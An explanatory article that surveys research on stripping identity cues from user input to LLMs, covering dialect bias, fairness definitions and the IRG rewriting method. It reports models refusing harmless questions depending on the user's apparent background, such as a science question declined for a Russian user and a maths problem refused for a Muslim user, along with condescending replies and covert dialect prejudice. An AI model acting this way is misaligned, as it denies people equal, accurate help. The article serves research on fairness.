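# Removing identity cues from user input to make language models fairer and safer

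## What identity cues are and why one would remove them

Large language models are the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The text users send them usually contains identity cues, meaning anything that suggests who the user is. A user may mention a religion or a job, give a name, or write in a regional or ethnic variety of English. Models sometimes change an answer or refuse to give one in response to these cues, so researchers have proposed removing them first. Identity-blind middleware is software that sits between the user and the model and removes or rewrites identity cues before the model answers.

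Suppose two people in Hanover, New Hampshire, each work more than 40 hours a week without overtime pay and ask a chatbot whether their employer is breaking the law. One opens with "I am a Christian", the other with "I am a Muslim". Because overtime law doesn't depend on religion, the layer that removes identity cues cuts both opening sentences, and the model receives the same text from each person, including the town, the hours, the missing pay and the question. The town has to stay because it determines which state's law applies, even though it also gives a small hint about the person's identity. If a third person opens with "I am sixteen", the layer should keep that sentence, since many places limit the hours a minor may work.

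The middleware therefore needs a relevance check, a step that decides whether the answer depends on the cue. *Identity-Robust Language Model Generation via Content Integrity Preservation* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) includes one in its three-stage rewriting method, written as a plain instruction to a language model. The model must keep a self-description if removing it would change the facts or rules the correct answer rests on, or if it is unsure. Otherwise it cuts the smallest clause that contains the description and leaves the rest of the wording unchanged.

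### Kinds of cue

Stated cues are the easiest to remove because the user declares an identity outright, as in "I am a senior citizen", usually in a phrase that software can find and cut. A name doesn't state an identity, but people and models associate many first names with a gender, race, religion or generation. Unstated cues are in the wording, grammar, topic or accent of a message. For example, African American English (AAE) is a rule-governed variety of English with its own verb forms, and no one can delete a writer's grammar without losing the sentence. Proxies are facts that correlate with an identity without being one, such as a college or a hobby. They are hard for a layer to handle because users often have a good reason to mention them, as with the town in the overtime question.

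Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026), in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, asked the same questions with several of these cues. In one question, a user with two days of unexplained weight loss asked whether to see a doctor. To signal that the user was Black, the researchers added a stored note that the user was a Black male, added a note that his name was Tyrone, translated the question into AAE ("I done had unexplained weight loss for two days"), or placed an earlier conversation about converting a 2011 Cadillac Escalade to electric power before it. They did the same with questions about salaries and the law, including the overtime question above, and sent 14.8 million prompts to three models.

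Different kinds of identity cue shift a model's answers differently. Tonneau and colleagues measured how far each cue moved each answer from the answer given without a cue, then correlated these shifts between cues. A correlation of 1 means two cues shifted the answers in the same pattern. Names from different lists correlated at about 0.99, names and stated labels at about 0.84, and African American English (AAE) and all the other cues at only about 0.49. A Black cue and a White cue of the same kind correlated at about 0.98, so the form of the cue mattered more than the group it pointed to.

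Part of the gap may come from the translation into AAE, which changes the wording of the question, whereas a name only adds a line above it. The prompts also forced one-word or one-number answers, which is not how most people use a chatbot. Still, testing a layer on "I am a Black man" shows little about how well it handles dialect.

### Where cues enter and what the layer can do

A layer that removes identity cues will miss many of them if it reads only the latest message. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024), a study from ChatGPT's maker, OpenAI, describes how a user's name reaches a chatbot. The name may appear in the message itself, for example in a résumé that the user wants revised, or earlier in a long conversation. Pi, a chatbot from the company Inflection, asked every user for a first name. ChatGPT has a Memory feature, which carries facts over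 from one chat to the next, and Custom Instructions, a free-text profile that the user fills in. In late 2024, ChatGPT had access to the user's name in roughly 15% of chats. The route made little difference to the gender biases that the study measured, since the results for Memory and Custom Instructions correlated at 0.97.

In speech, accent is also an identity cue. Transcription removes the sound but keeps the speaker's grammar and word choice, while a model that takes audio directly also receives the accent.

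The layer that removes identity cues should run immediately before the model, after the application has combined the message, the profile, the stored memories and the earlier turns into one input. If the application cleans the message and then attaches a memory containing the user's name, it reintroduces the cue.

The mildest way to remove an identity cue is to delete the clause that contains it. Where deletion would break the sentence, the software can swap in a neutral word, such as "individual" for "woman" or "they" for "she". The most drastic option is query rewriting, which replaces the user's message with another that is meant to ask for the same thing. Rewriting can remove cues in dialect and style, which deletion can't, but it also carries the most risk of changing the question by mistake.

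Even modest edits can leave identity cues in place. In *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, Christian and Mazor (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-4.1 a way to send cases about people such as loan applicants and employees to a fresh copy of itself, and told it to ignore race and gender. The versions it sent never stated either one, but a third of them kept the gendered pronouns.

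### What equal treatment would mean

People who propose a layer that removes identity cues want answers to be equally correct and complete no matter who seems to be asking. They also want refusals to be consistent, so that a model that answers a harmless question for one user answers it for another, and a dangerous request doesn't succeed because the asker claims a particular background. A refusal can be hard, where the model explicitly declines, or soft, where it evades the request without answering it. Equality alone is a poor target because, as Eloundou and colleagues remark, a chatbot that never responds has no name bias at all. A useful layer has to bring every user's answer up to the quality of the one the model gives when no cue is present.

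Computer scientists were arguing about hidden attributes well before chatbots. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, give the simplest standard, fairness through unawareness: an algorithm is fair as long as it makes no explicit use of a protected attribute such as race. Write $A$ for the protected attribute, $X$ for the other information about the person and $\hat{Y}$ for the output. Unawareness then requires only that

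$$\hat{Y} = f(X),$$

with $A$ absent from the inputs.

Dwork, Hardt and colleagues had already criticised this idea, which they called "fairness through blindness", in *Fairness Through Awareness* (2011). They object that other data often encode the deleted attribute. For example, they argue that deleting the "sex" and "interested in" fields from a gay man's Facebook profile almost surely does not hide that he is gay, because his friendships can reveal it. In redlining, the practice of denying loans to whole neighbourhoods, addresses similarly stand in for race. Such an encoding can do harm even if nobody involved has noticed it.

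Kusner and colleagues propose a stricter standard. A decision is counterfactually fair to a person if it would have come out the same had that person belonged to another group, with everything that follows from group membership changed as well:

$$P(\hat{Y}_{a} = y \mid x, a) = P(\hat{Y}_{a'} = y \mid x, a)$$

Here $a$ is the person's actual group, $a'$ is any other group, and $x$ is the remaining facts about the person. The subscript on $\hat{Y}$ means that one sets $A$ to that value and recomputes everything $A$ affects. The background factors $U$, which group membership doesn't influence, stay the same. The equation must hold for every possible output $y$. To check it, one infers $U$ from the facts about the person, changes $A$, and works out the new $X$ and the new prediction.

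Hiding an attribute can fail, as in their example of a car insurer. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and prefer red cars. Members of one race also prefer red cars, but they drive no more aggressively than anyone else. An insurer that doesn't use race but charges extra for red cars satisfies unawareness and still overcharges members of that race. Let $A$ be 1 for members of that race and 0 for others, let $U$ be aggressiveness, and let the preference for red cars be $X = A + U$. A price of $\lambda X$ rises by $\lambda$ when $A$ goes from 0 to 1, though the driver is no more dangerous. A price of $\lambda(X - A)$ equals $\lambda U$, so it doesn't change with $A$. But the insurer needs $A$ to compute $X - A$, so hiding race prevents this correction.

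How badly unawareness fails depends on how closely the remaining data are tied to the removed attributes. Kusner and colleagues used records of 21,790 US law students to predict first-year grades without using race or sex as inputs. When they changed a student's race in their causal model, the predictions still shifted, because race influenced the entrance scores and earlier grades that remained in the data. Changing a student's sex barely changed the predictions, because sex had little influence on those scores and grades. The test assumes that the causal model is correct, which data alone can't establish.

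In a chat, $A$ is the user's group and $X$ is the rest of the input. Cutting "I am a Muslim" achieves unawareness. It also guarantees equal treatment on a counterfactual pair, which is two inputs that differ only in an identity cue, because the cut makes them identical. But real users from different groups rarely send identical messages. They differ in dialect and in what they ask about, and the model still receives those differences. A layer can therefore pass every test built from counterfactual pairs and still leave real disparities in place. Eloundou and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their own tests, which vary the name and keep the message fixed.

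Full counterfactual fairness isn't quite right for a chatbot either. A Muslim user is more likely to ask about fasting in Ramadan and a Christian user about Lent, and the answers should differ. Kusner and colleagues allow for versions of their definition that permit some effects of group membership and forbid others. Someone then has to judge which effects are legitimate, and in middleware this happens in the relevance check.

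### Users and third persons

A system is judging the insurer's customers and the law students, which isn't true of most chatbot users. Eloundou and colleagues call fairness towards people being judged third-person fairness, and fairness towards the user first-person fairness. They suggest that people may use chatbots more to write their own résumés than to screen other people's.

Evidence about bias in screening models does not automatically apply to chatbots, or vice versa. A screening model usually returns a verdict, and researchers can count verdicts by group. A chatbot returns an explanation or a story, where bias may appear as simpler vocabulary or a different suggestion. An applicant's name is also part of the case being screened, while a chatbot user's name often comes from a stored profile and has nothing to do with the request.

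Removing the user's identity would also require different software from removing the identities of the people the user asks about. A layer that strips only a recruiter's identity from a chat leaves every applicant's name in the résumés the recruiter pastes in. A woman who asks for help with her own résumé is both user and subject, and she needs her name in the result. Eloundou and colleagues imagine a user called Lakisha writing a reference letter for Emily, where the reply affects them both.

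### Removing a fact or telling the model to ignore it

OpenAI's October 2024 account of ChatGPT, by Eloundou and colleagues, describes using an instruction where middleware would remove identity cues. The model receives the full Custom Instructions profile, along with a message that the profile "is not relevant to 99% of requests". The message instructs the model to consider quietly how closely the request relates to the profile, and to acknowledge the profile only if the connection is direct. The model therefore checks relevance itself, with the identity cues still in its input. They add that simply ignoring Custom Instructions and Memory is not the goal, since users fill them in for a reason.

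Christian and Mazor give reason to doubt that telling a model to ignore identity cues can replace removing them. They wrote 65 yes-or-no decisions about a person, such as whether to approve a loan, in eight versions that varied race and gender and one "blind" version that mentioned neither. They then measured how far each answer was from the blind answer, in log odds of "yes". For GPT-4.1, the average distance was 3.85. Telling the model to ignore race and gender raised it to 4.64, and asking what it would have decided without knowing them raised it to 9.24. For Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, the corresponding distances were 1.34, 2.49 and 5.46. The instructions did reduce some of the average advantage of one group over another, but they moved individual decisions further from the blind ones.

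Giving the model a redacted copy of the case didn't fix this while the original case stayed in the conversation. GPT-4.1's distance was still 7.25. Having a fresh copy of the model answer the redacted case, then giving that answer to the model in the conversation, did work. Both models mostly adopted the answer, and the distance fell below its starting value.

That is a good argument for a layer that withholds the cue, but the decisions concerned people other than the user, and both models are old by the standards of late 2026. The closest test involving the user had the models take sides in 60 disputes to which the user was a party. GPT-4.1 favoured the user on average, and an instruction not to do so made it favour the opponent. However, the models had to ignore which side the user was on, which is different from ignoring a name or a religion. For names, ChatGPT's arrangement may be adequate,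 because Eloundou and colleagues found no statistically significant difference in answer quality by the gender or race that a name suggests.

Cue removal can also help audit models outside live conversations. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) describes an automated audit in which a model rewrites an existing conversation to remove identity markers, flattery and stated opinions, unless the task needs them. A fresh copy of the audited model answers the rewritten version, and the audit compares its reply with the original one. A bad rewrite in the audit spoils one comparison, while in middleware it gives the user an answer to the wrong question.

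## How identity cues change the quality of answers

Removing identity cues risks a bad rewrite, so whether it is worthwhile depends on how much the cues change the answers. The loss in quality varies widely with the cue and the model. Adding a short biography of an Iranian user with little schooling lowered one 2024 model's score on science exam questions by 26 percentage points. Writing in African American English lowered the score of GPT-5.5, a much newer model, by about 3 points on reasoning problems. Asking for a letter signed with a woman's name instead of a man's made no measurable difference to the letter.

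### Stated background

*LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, 2024) compares models' scores on multiple-choice questions with and without a short user biography placed before each question. The test used 817 questions from TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, and 1,000 from SciQ, a set of science exam questions. The models were GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude Opus and Meta's small Llama 3 8B. Refusals counted as wrong answers.

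One experiment used pairs of biographies to isolate the effect of education. Each pair had the same hobbies and very similar wording, but one biography described a well-educated user and the other a user with little schooling. Claude got 95.6% of the SciQ questions right without a biography. It scored 94.1% for the educated American and 94.8% for the educated Iranian. With little schooling, the American's score was 91.7% and the Iranian's 69.3%. GPT-4 showed no significant differences in this comparison. Llama 3 did worse on SciQ with every biography, and its score for the educated American fell from 88.7% to 67.4%. For that model, the presence of any biography before the question seems to have caused much of the drop.

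Country alone mattered less in a separate comparison, which used real biographies of PhD students with the names, countries and universities changed. GPT-4 and Llama 3 scored about the same for American, Iranian and Chinese students. Claude's TruthfulQA score fell from 78.2% without a biography to 75.8% for the Iranian man and 72.3% for the Iranian woman, but rose to 82.2% for the Chinese man and 81.0% for the Chinese woman. When the users had little schooling, even GPT-4's SciQ score fell by 2 to 3 points for every country, and Claude scored about 92% for the Americans, 84% for the Chinese users and 80% for the Iranians.

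All three models also scored significantly lower on TruthfulQA for non-native speakers of English, and the largest drop overall was for a non-native speaker with little schooling. But these biographies make it hard to know how much deleting stated cues would have helped. One user, Alexei, says that he comes from a Russian village and had little schooling, and his grammar also suggests that he is foreign and less educated: "I speak English but not fancy, yes?" If software had deleted the statements but kept the grammar, some of the drop might have remained. A language model wrote many of the biographies, and the researchers acknowledge that these caricatures may exaggerate the effects.

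Refusals account for part of Claude's drop in accuracy. It declined 10.9% of questions from foreign users with little schooling, against 3.6% when it was given no user biography. One SciQ question was about which bombs release much more of their energy as heat than conventional ones. Claude correctly answered "nuclear" when given no biography, but for a Russian user it declined to discuss explosives and suggested talking about fishing or folk music. The researchers read the refusals and found condescending or mocking language in about 44% of those to less educated users, and some replies imitated broken English.

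Poole-Dayan and colleagues suspect that training models on people's ratings of their answers causes the drop in accuracy. Raters who know little about a topic may prefer answers that confirm what they already believe, so a model could learn to give less accurate answers to people who seem less informed. The researchers didn't test this explanation. All three models are more than two years old, so the figures show how much harm a user's stated background could do in 2024 but don't provide an estimate for current models.

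### Dialect

The evidence on dialect is more recent and better controlled. In *Assessing Dialect Fairness and Robustness of Large Language Models in Reasoning Tasks*, Lin, Mao and colleagues (2024) built ReDial, a set of 1,216 problems, each written in both African American English (AAE) and standard English, the variety that schools and institutions favour. The originals came from seven existing benchmarks of programming, mathematics, logic and planning. Thirteen AAE speakers rewrote them, and those who rewrote the programming problems had a background in computer science. The AAE speakers checked one another's versions for naturalness, and people who don't speak AAE checked that the rewrites kept every number and condition. Each problem has a known answer, so researchers can score replies for correctness without judging their style.

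Every model did worse in African American English (AAE), and the loss was statistically significant for all but Llama 3 8B. GPT-4o fell from 83.2% to 71.6%. OpenAI's o1, which reasons at length before it answers, fell from 89.2% to 86.6%. About four-fifths of GPT-4o's loss came from planning problems, which ask how long a set of tasks will take when some can run at the same time. Its score on those dropped from 78.3% to 31.2%. When the researchers told GPT-4o to work step by step, its score on the AAE planning problems rose to 66.2% and its overall gap shrank to about 4 points.

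Unfamiliar wording explains only part of the gap. Lin and colleagues added typos to the standard English problems until they were as hard for the models to predict as the AAE versions, and the larger models still did better on the versions with typos. Inserting AAE grammar by rule also did less harm than the human rewrites, which also change whole phrases. For example, one AAE speaker changed "encode the answer" to "wrap it up". In one programming problem, GPT-4o interpreted "you gon' write a python function" as a general statement and missed the instruction to give the function a particular name.

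Lin and colleagues also told the models to restate each problem in standard English before answering. This generally helped, but the models still scored lower on the AAE problems than they ordinarily did on the standard English ones.

Yang (2026), in *The Dialect Tax*, corrected errors in ReDial, turned it into a multiple-choice test of 1,200 problems, and repeated the test with newer models. All eight models scored between 1.5 and 5.7 points lower in AAE, whether they reasoned step by step or answered at once. The table compares some results from the original and revised tests.

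| Model | Test | Standard English (%) | AAE (%) | Loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, answering at once | Original | 83.2 | 71.6 | 11.6 |
| GPT-4o, step by step | Original | 82.6 | 78.4 | 4.3 |
| o1 | Original | 89.2 | 86.6 | 2.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, step by step | Original | 86.8 | 81.1 | 5.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, step by step | Original | 75.9 | 71.1 | 4.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, step by step | Revised | 73.7 | 69.3 | 4.4 |
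| GPT-5.5, step by step | Revised | 91.1 | 88.0 | 3.1 |
| GPT-5.5, answering at once | Revised | 63.3 | 59.6 | 3.7 |
| GPT-5.5 mini, step by step | Revised | 90.1 | 86.7 | 3.4 |

Scores from the two tests aren't strictly comparable, but Llama 3.1 70B lost a similar amount on both, so the revision probably didn't change the size of the gap much. If so, GPT-5.5 is no closer to equal treatment than o1 was. Because GPT-5.5 rarely fails, its 3-point loss amounts to about a third more errors, from 8.9% of the standard English problems to 12.0% of the AAE ones.

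One possible cause of the accuracy gap is the tokenizer, which splits text into the short pieces, or tokens, that a model reads. A tokenizer might keep "building" whole but split "buildin'" into three tokens, and AAE texts need on average 0.07 more tokens per word. To test this explanation, Yang gave nine open models the problems one character at a time in both varieties. The accuracy gap widened in five models and narrowed in four. A simple classifier using only a model's internal activity could still tell the two varieties apart at least 86% of the time.

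The nine models had at most 12 billion parameters and didn't include GPT-5.5. Replacing the tokenizer in a trained model doesn't remove the gap, but Yang changed the tokenizer only after training, so tokenizers may still help create the gap while a model learns.

Yang's other measurements suggest that models learn AAE as something foreign. During training, each text changes a model's weights, its internal settings, and two versions of one problem should change them in similar ways. In nine base models, the changes from the AAE and standard English versions of a problem had an average similarity of only 0.35, compared with 0.57 for two unrelated documents in standard English. Poor translation is unlikely to explain the gap, because an embedding model, which represents the meaning of a text as numbers, rated AAE tweets and their standard English versions as close in meaning.

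Later training doesn't reliably correct the problem. Developers use reward models to score a language model's replies and train it to give better ones. Yang gave ten reward models the same correct answer after an AAE question and after its standard English equivalent. On average, their scores favoured standard English for programming and AAE for planning, though the differences were small. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites an earlier study in which reward models more often gave AAE lower scores. If the gap is in the weights, a developer can retrain the model or change the text that reaches it, for example with a layer that rewrites dialect.

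### Hedged and direct wording

Subtler differences in wording also change what a model writes. Linguists call the formality and directness of someone's language its register, and some registers are more common among women or men. In *It's How You Ask*, Van Koevering and Field (2026) took 427 real requests for emails, job applications and resignation letters from WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations, and had GPT-4 rewrite each one in two ways. The first version used features linguists have found more often in women's language, such as "maybe", "isn't it?", warm adjectives, and "we" in place of "I". The second was direct and plain. For a request for a British tourist visa cover letter, the first version asked for help "if it's not too much trouble", and the second began "Write a cover letter".

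Four models, including GPT-4, tended to answer the hedged requests in simpler language, most clearly for emails and job applications. GPT-4's replies were also less formal. On a formality scale that rises with the share of nouns and similar words, its emails scored 60.2 after hedged requests and 63.1 after direct ones, and its job applications scored 66.0 and 67.7 respectively. The text was roughly a third to half a US school grade easier to read. The 27 resignation letters were too few to show a clear pattern. The politeness of the replies didn't change, even though the hedged requests were far more polite than the direct ones.

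When Van Koevering and Field added an instruction to sign off with a common man's or woman's name, none of their measures of complexity changed significantly with the gender of the name. This is consistent with what Eloundou and colleagues found for names in ChatGPT, although a name may matter more when an employer is judging an applicant. Hiding the names in Van Koevering and Field's test would not have removed the difference between hedged and direct requests.

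A simpler reply isn't always worse. An email that schedules a mid-year review should probably be easy to read, and long words can hurt a cover letter. Van Koevering and Field mostly measured wording, not whether a letter got anyone an interview. Their test in which GPT-4 compared 105 pairs of its own letters gives weak evidence of harm. GPT-4 rated the writer of the directly requested letter as more competent in 25 pairs and the other writer in 11, and it rated 67 pairs as ties.

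The experiment may also exaggerate the effect on ordinary users. The hedged email requests contained nine hedges on average, and human raters scored the hedged rewrites 3.4 for realism on a five-point scale, compared with 4.3 for the direct ones. Still, most people don't choose these habits of speech deliberately, so telling users to be more direct wouldn't help much.

### Why hiding race leaves dialect bias in place

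Models can treat a stated race and a dialect in opposite ways. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) showed this in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*. They adapted a method from linguistics in which listeners hear recordings in two dialects and describe the speakers. They gave 12 models, ranging from GPT-2 to GPT-4, tweets in African American English (AAE) and standard English, and asked what the writer was like. In one pair, the AAE version began "I be so happy when I wake up" and the standard English version began "I am so happy when I wake up". Neither the tweets nor the questions mentioned race.

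The adjectives that GPT-2 and two other early models linked most strongly with African American English (AAE) included "ignorant", "lazy" and "stupid". Americans had picked the same three words for African Americans in surveys from 1933 and 1951. Across the models, the associations with AAE were more negative than any that researchers have recorded among people. When Hofmann and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 directly about African Americans, however, the leading adjectives were all positive. Developers had trained both models on human ratings of their output, which made their open statements about African Americans more favourable but did not change their associations with the dialect.

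These associations also affected the models' decisions. The models assigned less prestigious jobs to AAE speakers than to speakers of standard English. In a hypothetical murder case, they chose the death penalty more often when the defendant's statement was in AAE.

Hofmann and colleagues ran the same tests on Appalachian English and on text with random errors, and found that a general bias against non-standard text doesn't explain the results. Each AAE feature they examined, such as "finna" for "about to", triggered the stereotypes by itself, and texts with more of these features triggered them more strongly. A rewrite that removes only some of the features would therefore probably weaken the stereotyping without eliminating it.

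*Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026) found similar prejudice in newer models, including DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 8B. The models rated 2,019 pairs of tweets on 12 traits and scored the African American English (AAE) versions lower on intelligence and politeness and higher on aggression. The gap grew when a model saw both versions together, as it might when ranking job candidates.

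Naming the dialect in the prompt widened the gap further, which seems to contradict Hofmann and colleagues. But they asked about African Americans as a group, while Kondapally and colleagues labeled a particular tweet, and a model may well respond differently to the two. Removing a label could therefore help in some cases, but it would not remove the prejudice that appears without one.

Both studies examine how models judge a writer, not how they answer a user's question. A model that associates AAE with low intelligence might still solve an AAE speaker's maths problem correctly, and neither study tests whether the stereotypes cause the errors on ReDial.

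### Results that change with the cue

Dialect can change a model's answers even when the model doesn't identify the user's race. Tonneau and colleagues asked their three models to infer race from the same prompts they had used for advice on health, salaries and the law. GPT-5.2 identified the user as Black in 99.3% of the prompts that stated it, but in only 9.7% of those written in African American English (AAE). OLMo 2, an open model, never did so from AAE, yet dialect changed its answers more than any other model's. A model's stated guess may not reflect all the cues that affect its answers, so a developer can't check a layer that removes identity cues just by asking the model who the user is.

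The wording of a prompt seems to affect the answer in itself. The prompt's reading level helped predict the answer in all nine combinations of model and topic, and the model's guess about the user's race helped in seven. African American English lowered the measured reading level, and earlier conversations raised it.

Cues for the same group can lead to opposite conclusions about bias. Tonneau and colleagues compared the average answers for Black and White users separately for names, dialect, conversation history and stated labels. In eight of the nine combinations, one cue gave Black users higher results than White users and another gave them lower results, both by clear statistical margins. The same happened for men and women in eight of nine. An audit using a single cue would have disagreed with the direction most cues showed 32% of the time for race and 23% for gender. Most cues could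 also be wrong about real users, but their disagreement makes any single cue unreliable for measuring bias.

Dialect differed from the majority in six of the nine combinations and conversation history in five, while names rarely did. Names produced almost no average difference between Black and White users, so a developer who tests identity-blind middleware by swapping names may find equal answers whether or not the middleware works. Refusals need a separate test, because the one-word and one-number answers in this study can't show whether stated identity and dialect affect refusals differently.

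## Finding and deleting stated identity in a query

Identity-Robust Generation (IRG) is a three-stage rewriting method that Zhang and colleagues published in July 2026. It removes only stated identity cues, and can restore the identity at the end to adjust the answer's style. A developer can put it in front of any chatbot, because it needs no retraining or access to the model's weights. In tests, it made models' scores more equal across users who declared different identities. But those tests can't show how much of the original inequality came from identity and how much from chance. They also mostly required IRG to delete a sentence that the researchers had added.

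### One query through the three stages

One of the paper's example queries opens with "I am a high school student", followed by the question "What is the sign of the covenant for Jewish males?" In the first stage, an entity recognizer scans the query. This small model marks words in given categories, such as age, race, education level and gender. It should mark "high school student", "Jewish" and "males".

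A language model then checks whether each marked term is relevant to the question. A high school student and a retired judge need the same fact, so "high school student" can be deleted. "Jewish males" stays because, without it, nobody could tell whose covenant the question is about.

In the second stage, the model deletes the opening sentence and leaves the question unchanged. Nothing in the shortened query suggests that the user is at school, and the chatbot's answer to it is circumcision.

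In the optional third stage, the model sees the user's identity again, together with the finished answer, and may change only the presentation. For a high school student, it might add that circumcision means removing the foreskin. A final check compares the two versions, and if the meaning has changed, for instance because the simpler version describes a bar mitzvah, the user gets the answer from the second stage. A direct request about style, such as "use bullet points", stays in the query through the first two stages because it isn't an identity term.

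The relevance check sometimes removes words the question needs or keeps ones it doesn't. It replaced "woman" with "person" in "What does it mean when a woman has short hair?", although the question is about women. It also kept "I am a full-time worker" in front of a question about whether Americans have been working longer hours. The user's own job has no bearing on the national trend, but it shares a topic with the question, which probably caused the error. Removing a needed word is worse, because keeping a needless one only leaves the user where they would have been without the layer.

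IRG tells the model to keep a term when unsure, which reduces the risk of the worse error. However, the same instruction justifies keeping a term only if the answer would be "entirely different" without it. Many facts change only part of an answer. A user's age might change one line of advice about exercise, and a model that took the instruction literally would delete the age. The rewriting instruction in *From Constitutions to Control* instead lists kinds of question in which identity should stay, including discrimination, accessibility, medical risk, legal rights, translation and cultural context. With such a list, the model might have kept "woman" in the query about short hair, though no list will cover every question whose answer depends on who is asking.

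### Why the method changes the query

Zhang and colleagues edit the query because they think identity cues change only what a model writes and leave its knowledge intact. In the paper's January 2026 preprint, they tested this on Meta's Llama 3.3 70B by training probes (small classifiers that read a model's internal activity) to tell true answers from false ones. The probes were right 86% to 87% of the time whichever identity the prompt stated, while the accuracy of the written answers differed by up to 3.8% between identities.

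The comparison probably makes the model's internal knowledge look a little steadier than it is, because the probe figure is an average over the ten best-performing attention heads (the parts of the model that relate words to one another), and averaging smooths out variation. Still, if the model represents the right answer internally but writes the wrong one, changing the prompt is a sensible place to start.

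### Measuring how unequal the answers are

The test uses personalization bias (PB), the average distance of each identity's score from the mean score over all identities:

$$\mathrm{PB} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{I}|}\sum_{i \in \mathcal{I}} |s_i - \bar{s}|$$

Here $\mathcal{I}$ is the set of identities, $s_i$ is the model's score for identity $i$, and $\bar{s}$ is the mean score. Suppose a model scores 80, 81, 79 and 76 for four identities. The mean is 79, the distances from it are 1, 2, 0 and 3, and PB is 6/4, or 1.5 points. PB doesn't show which group got the worst answers. It also means little unless accuracy is reported with it, because a model that scores 40 for every identity has a PB of 0.

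The measure comes from *Exploring Safety-Utility Trade-Offs in Personalized Language Models* (Vijjini, Basu Roy Chowdhury and Chaturvedi, 2024). The paper's version of PB squares the distances, averages them and takes the square root, which gives large gaps more weight. It gives 1.87 for the four scores above. One example in the paper is a maths problem about the profit from renovating and reselling a house. A model attempted the problem for an anonymous user, but when told the user was Muslim, it replied that flipping houses was illegal.

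Zhang and colleagues may also have used the squared version, despite their formula. For Llama on TruthfulQA, their preprint gives a PB of 0.894 and a standard deviation equal to 1.12% of the mean, which is about 0.9 points at an accuracy near 80%. An average of plain distances would normally be about a fifth lower than the standard deviation. The choice matters little for percentage reductions, but anyone comparing PB scores between papers should check which version each paper used.

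### What the tests found

The published tests cover 18 identities in six categories: education, religion, race, career, age and gender. Each prompt states one identity in a sentence such as "I am a senior citizen". Vijjini and colleagues had chosen this template because, with it, GPT-3.5 usually retained the user's identity and never treated it as its own. The models tested are Llama 3.3 70B, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B and Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, all of which have downloadable weights.

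The questions come from four benchmarks. TruthfulQA contributes 790 questions with two options each, and MMLU-Pro contributes 2,500 harder questions with ten options each. AmbigQA has 5,000 ambiguous questions, and the model must list every interpretation of each one with its answer. Do-Not-Answer has 939 harmful requests that a model should refuse.

Zhang and colleagues report that IRG lowered PB by 66.3% on average compared with leaving the prompt alone. The reductions they report are 77% on TruthfulQA, 89% on MMLU-Pro, 73% on AmbigQA and 45% on Do-Not-Answer. The January preprint gives a higher headline figure of 77.4%, but it compared IRG only with a prompt instruction. It also used a different set of harmful requests, StrongReject, and reports a 57% reduction on it.

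Recomputing the published reductions from the paper's main results gives slightly lower numbers. The Do-Not-Answer reduction is 41%, and the average over all 12 combinations of model and benchmark is 64.7%. More importantly, one model accounts for most of the MMLU-Pro result. The preprint's MMLU-Pro scores show how this happens:

| Model | PB, prompt left alone | PB, prompt instruction | PB, IRG | Reduction with IRG |
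|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20B | 4.48 | 0.61 | 0.25 | 94% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.20 | 63% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.17 | 53% |
| Mean of the three | 1.79 | 0.49 | 0.20 | 89% |

The 89% compares the two means, so it mostly reflects gpt-oss, the model with by far the largest PB. Without gpt-oss, the published reduction on MMLU-Pro is about 56%. That is still a large relative reduction, but the original gap was only about half a point.

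It isn't clear why gpt-oss was so uneven. One possible cause is the 512-token limit on each reply. The model writes out its reasoning before it answers, so it may sometimes have run out of tokens on hard questions, more often for some prompts than for others. If so, part of the 4.48 came from cut-off replies and had little to do with how the model treats different users.

### Instructions as the alternative

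The simplest alternative to deletion is to instruct the model in the prompt to answer without using or assuming any user identity. This lowered PB by 11% on TruthfulQA, 73% on MMLU-Pro and 10% on AmbigQA. Almost all of the MMLU-Pro reduction again comes from gpt-oss, as the table shows. On Do-Not-Answer, the instruction made refusals less equal. Zhang and colleagues report that PB rose by 11%, but their main results show an increase of about 42%.

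Vijjini and colleagues had more success with instructions. Their best instruction lowered PB for Llama 3.1 8B from 3.53 to 1.84, measured on a score that combined general knowledge with refusals of unsafe requests. However, the instructions often lowered overall accuracy, so results became more equal partly because answers got slightly worse for everyone.

The published paper adds two more methods to the comparison. In re-prompting, the model revises its first answer to remove bias. Dual-direction prompting steers the model towards facts unrelated to social groups. The next table gives PB for all five approaches in the paper's additional tests. The Llama tests phrase the identity in other ways, and the Qwen3 tests use four combined identities, such as "a middle-aged Muslim".

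| Test | Prompt left alone | Prompt instruction | Re-prompting | Dual-direction prompting | IRG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, TruthfulQA | 0.589 | 0.559 | 0.312 | 0.227 | 0.114 |
| Llama 3.3, TruthfulQA, identity as category and value | 0.897 | 0.920 | 0.560 | 0.243 | 0.335 |
| Llama 3.3, TruthfulQA, identity as the user's perspective | 1.347 | 0.900 | 0.881 | 0.408 | 0.381 |
| Qwen3, TruthfulQA | 0.712 | 0.759 | 0.633 | 0.570 | 0.169 |
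| Qwen3, MMLU-Pro | 0.559 | 0.234 | 0.208 | 0.415 | 0.134 |
| Qwen3, AmbigQA | 0.426 | 0.398 | 0.250 | 0.234 | 0.171 |
| Qwen3, Do-Not-Answer | 0.506 | 0.200 | 0.772 | 0.319 | 0.259 |

IRG has the lowest PB in five of the seven rows and is close to the lowest in the other two. The prompt instruction is erratic. With Qwen3, it has the best score on harmful requests and the worst on TruthfulQA. This fits Christian and Mazor's finding that telling a model to ignore a fact is a poor substitute for withholding it.

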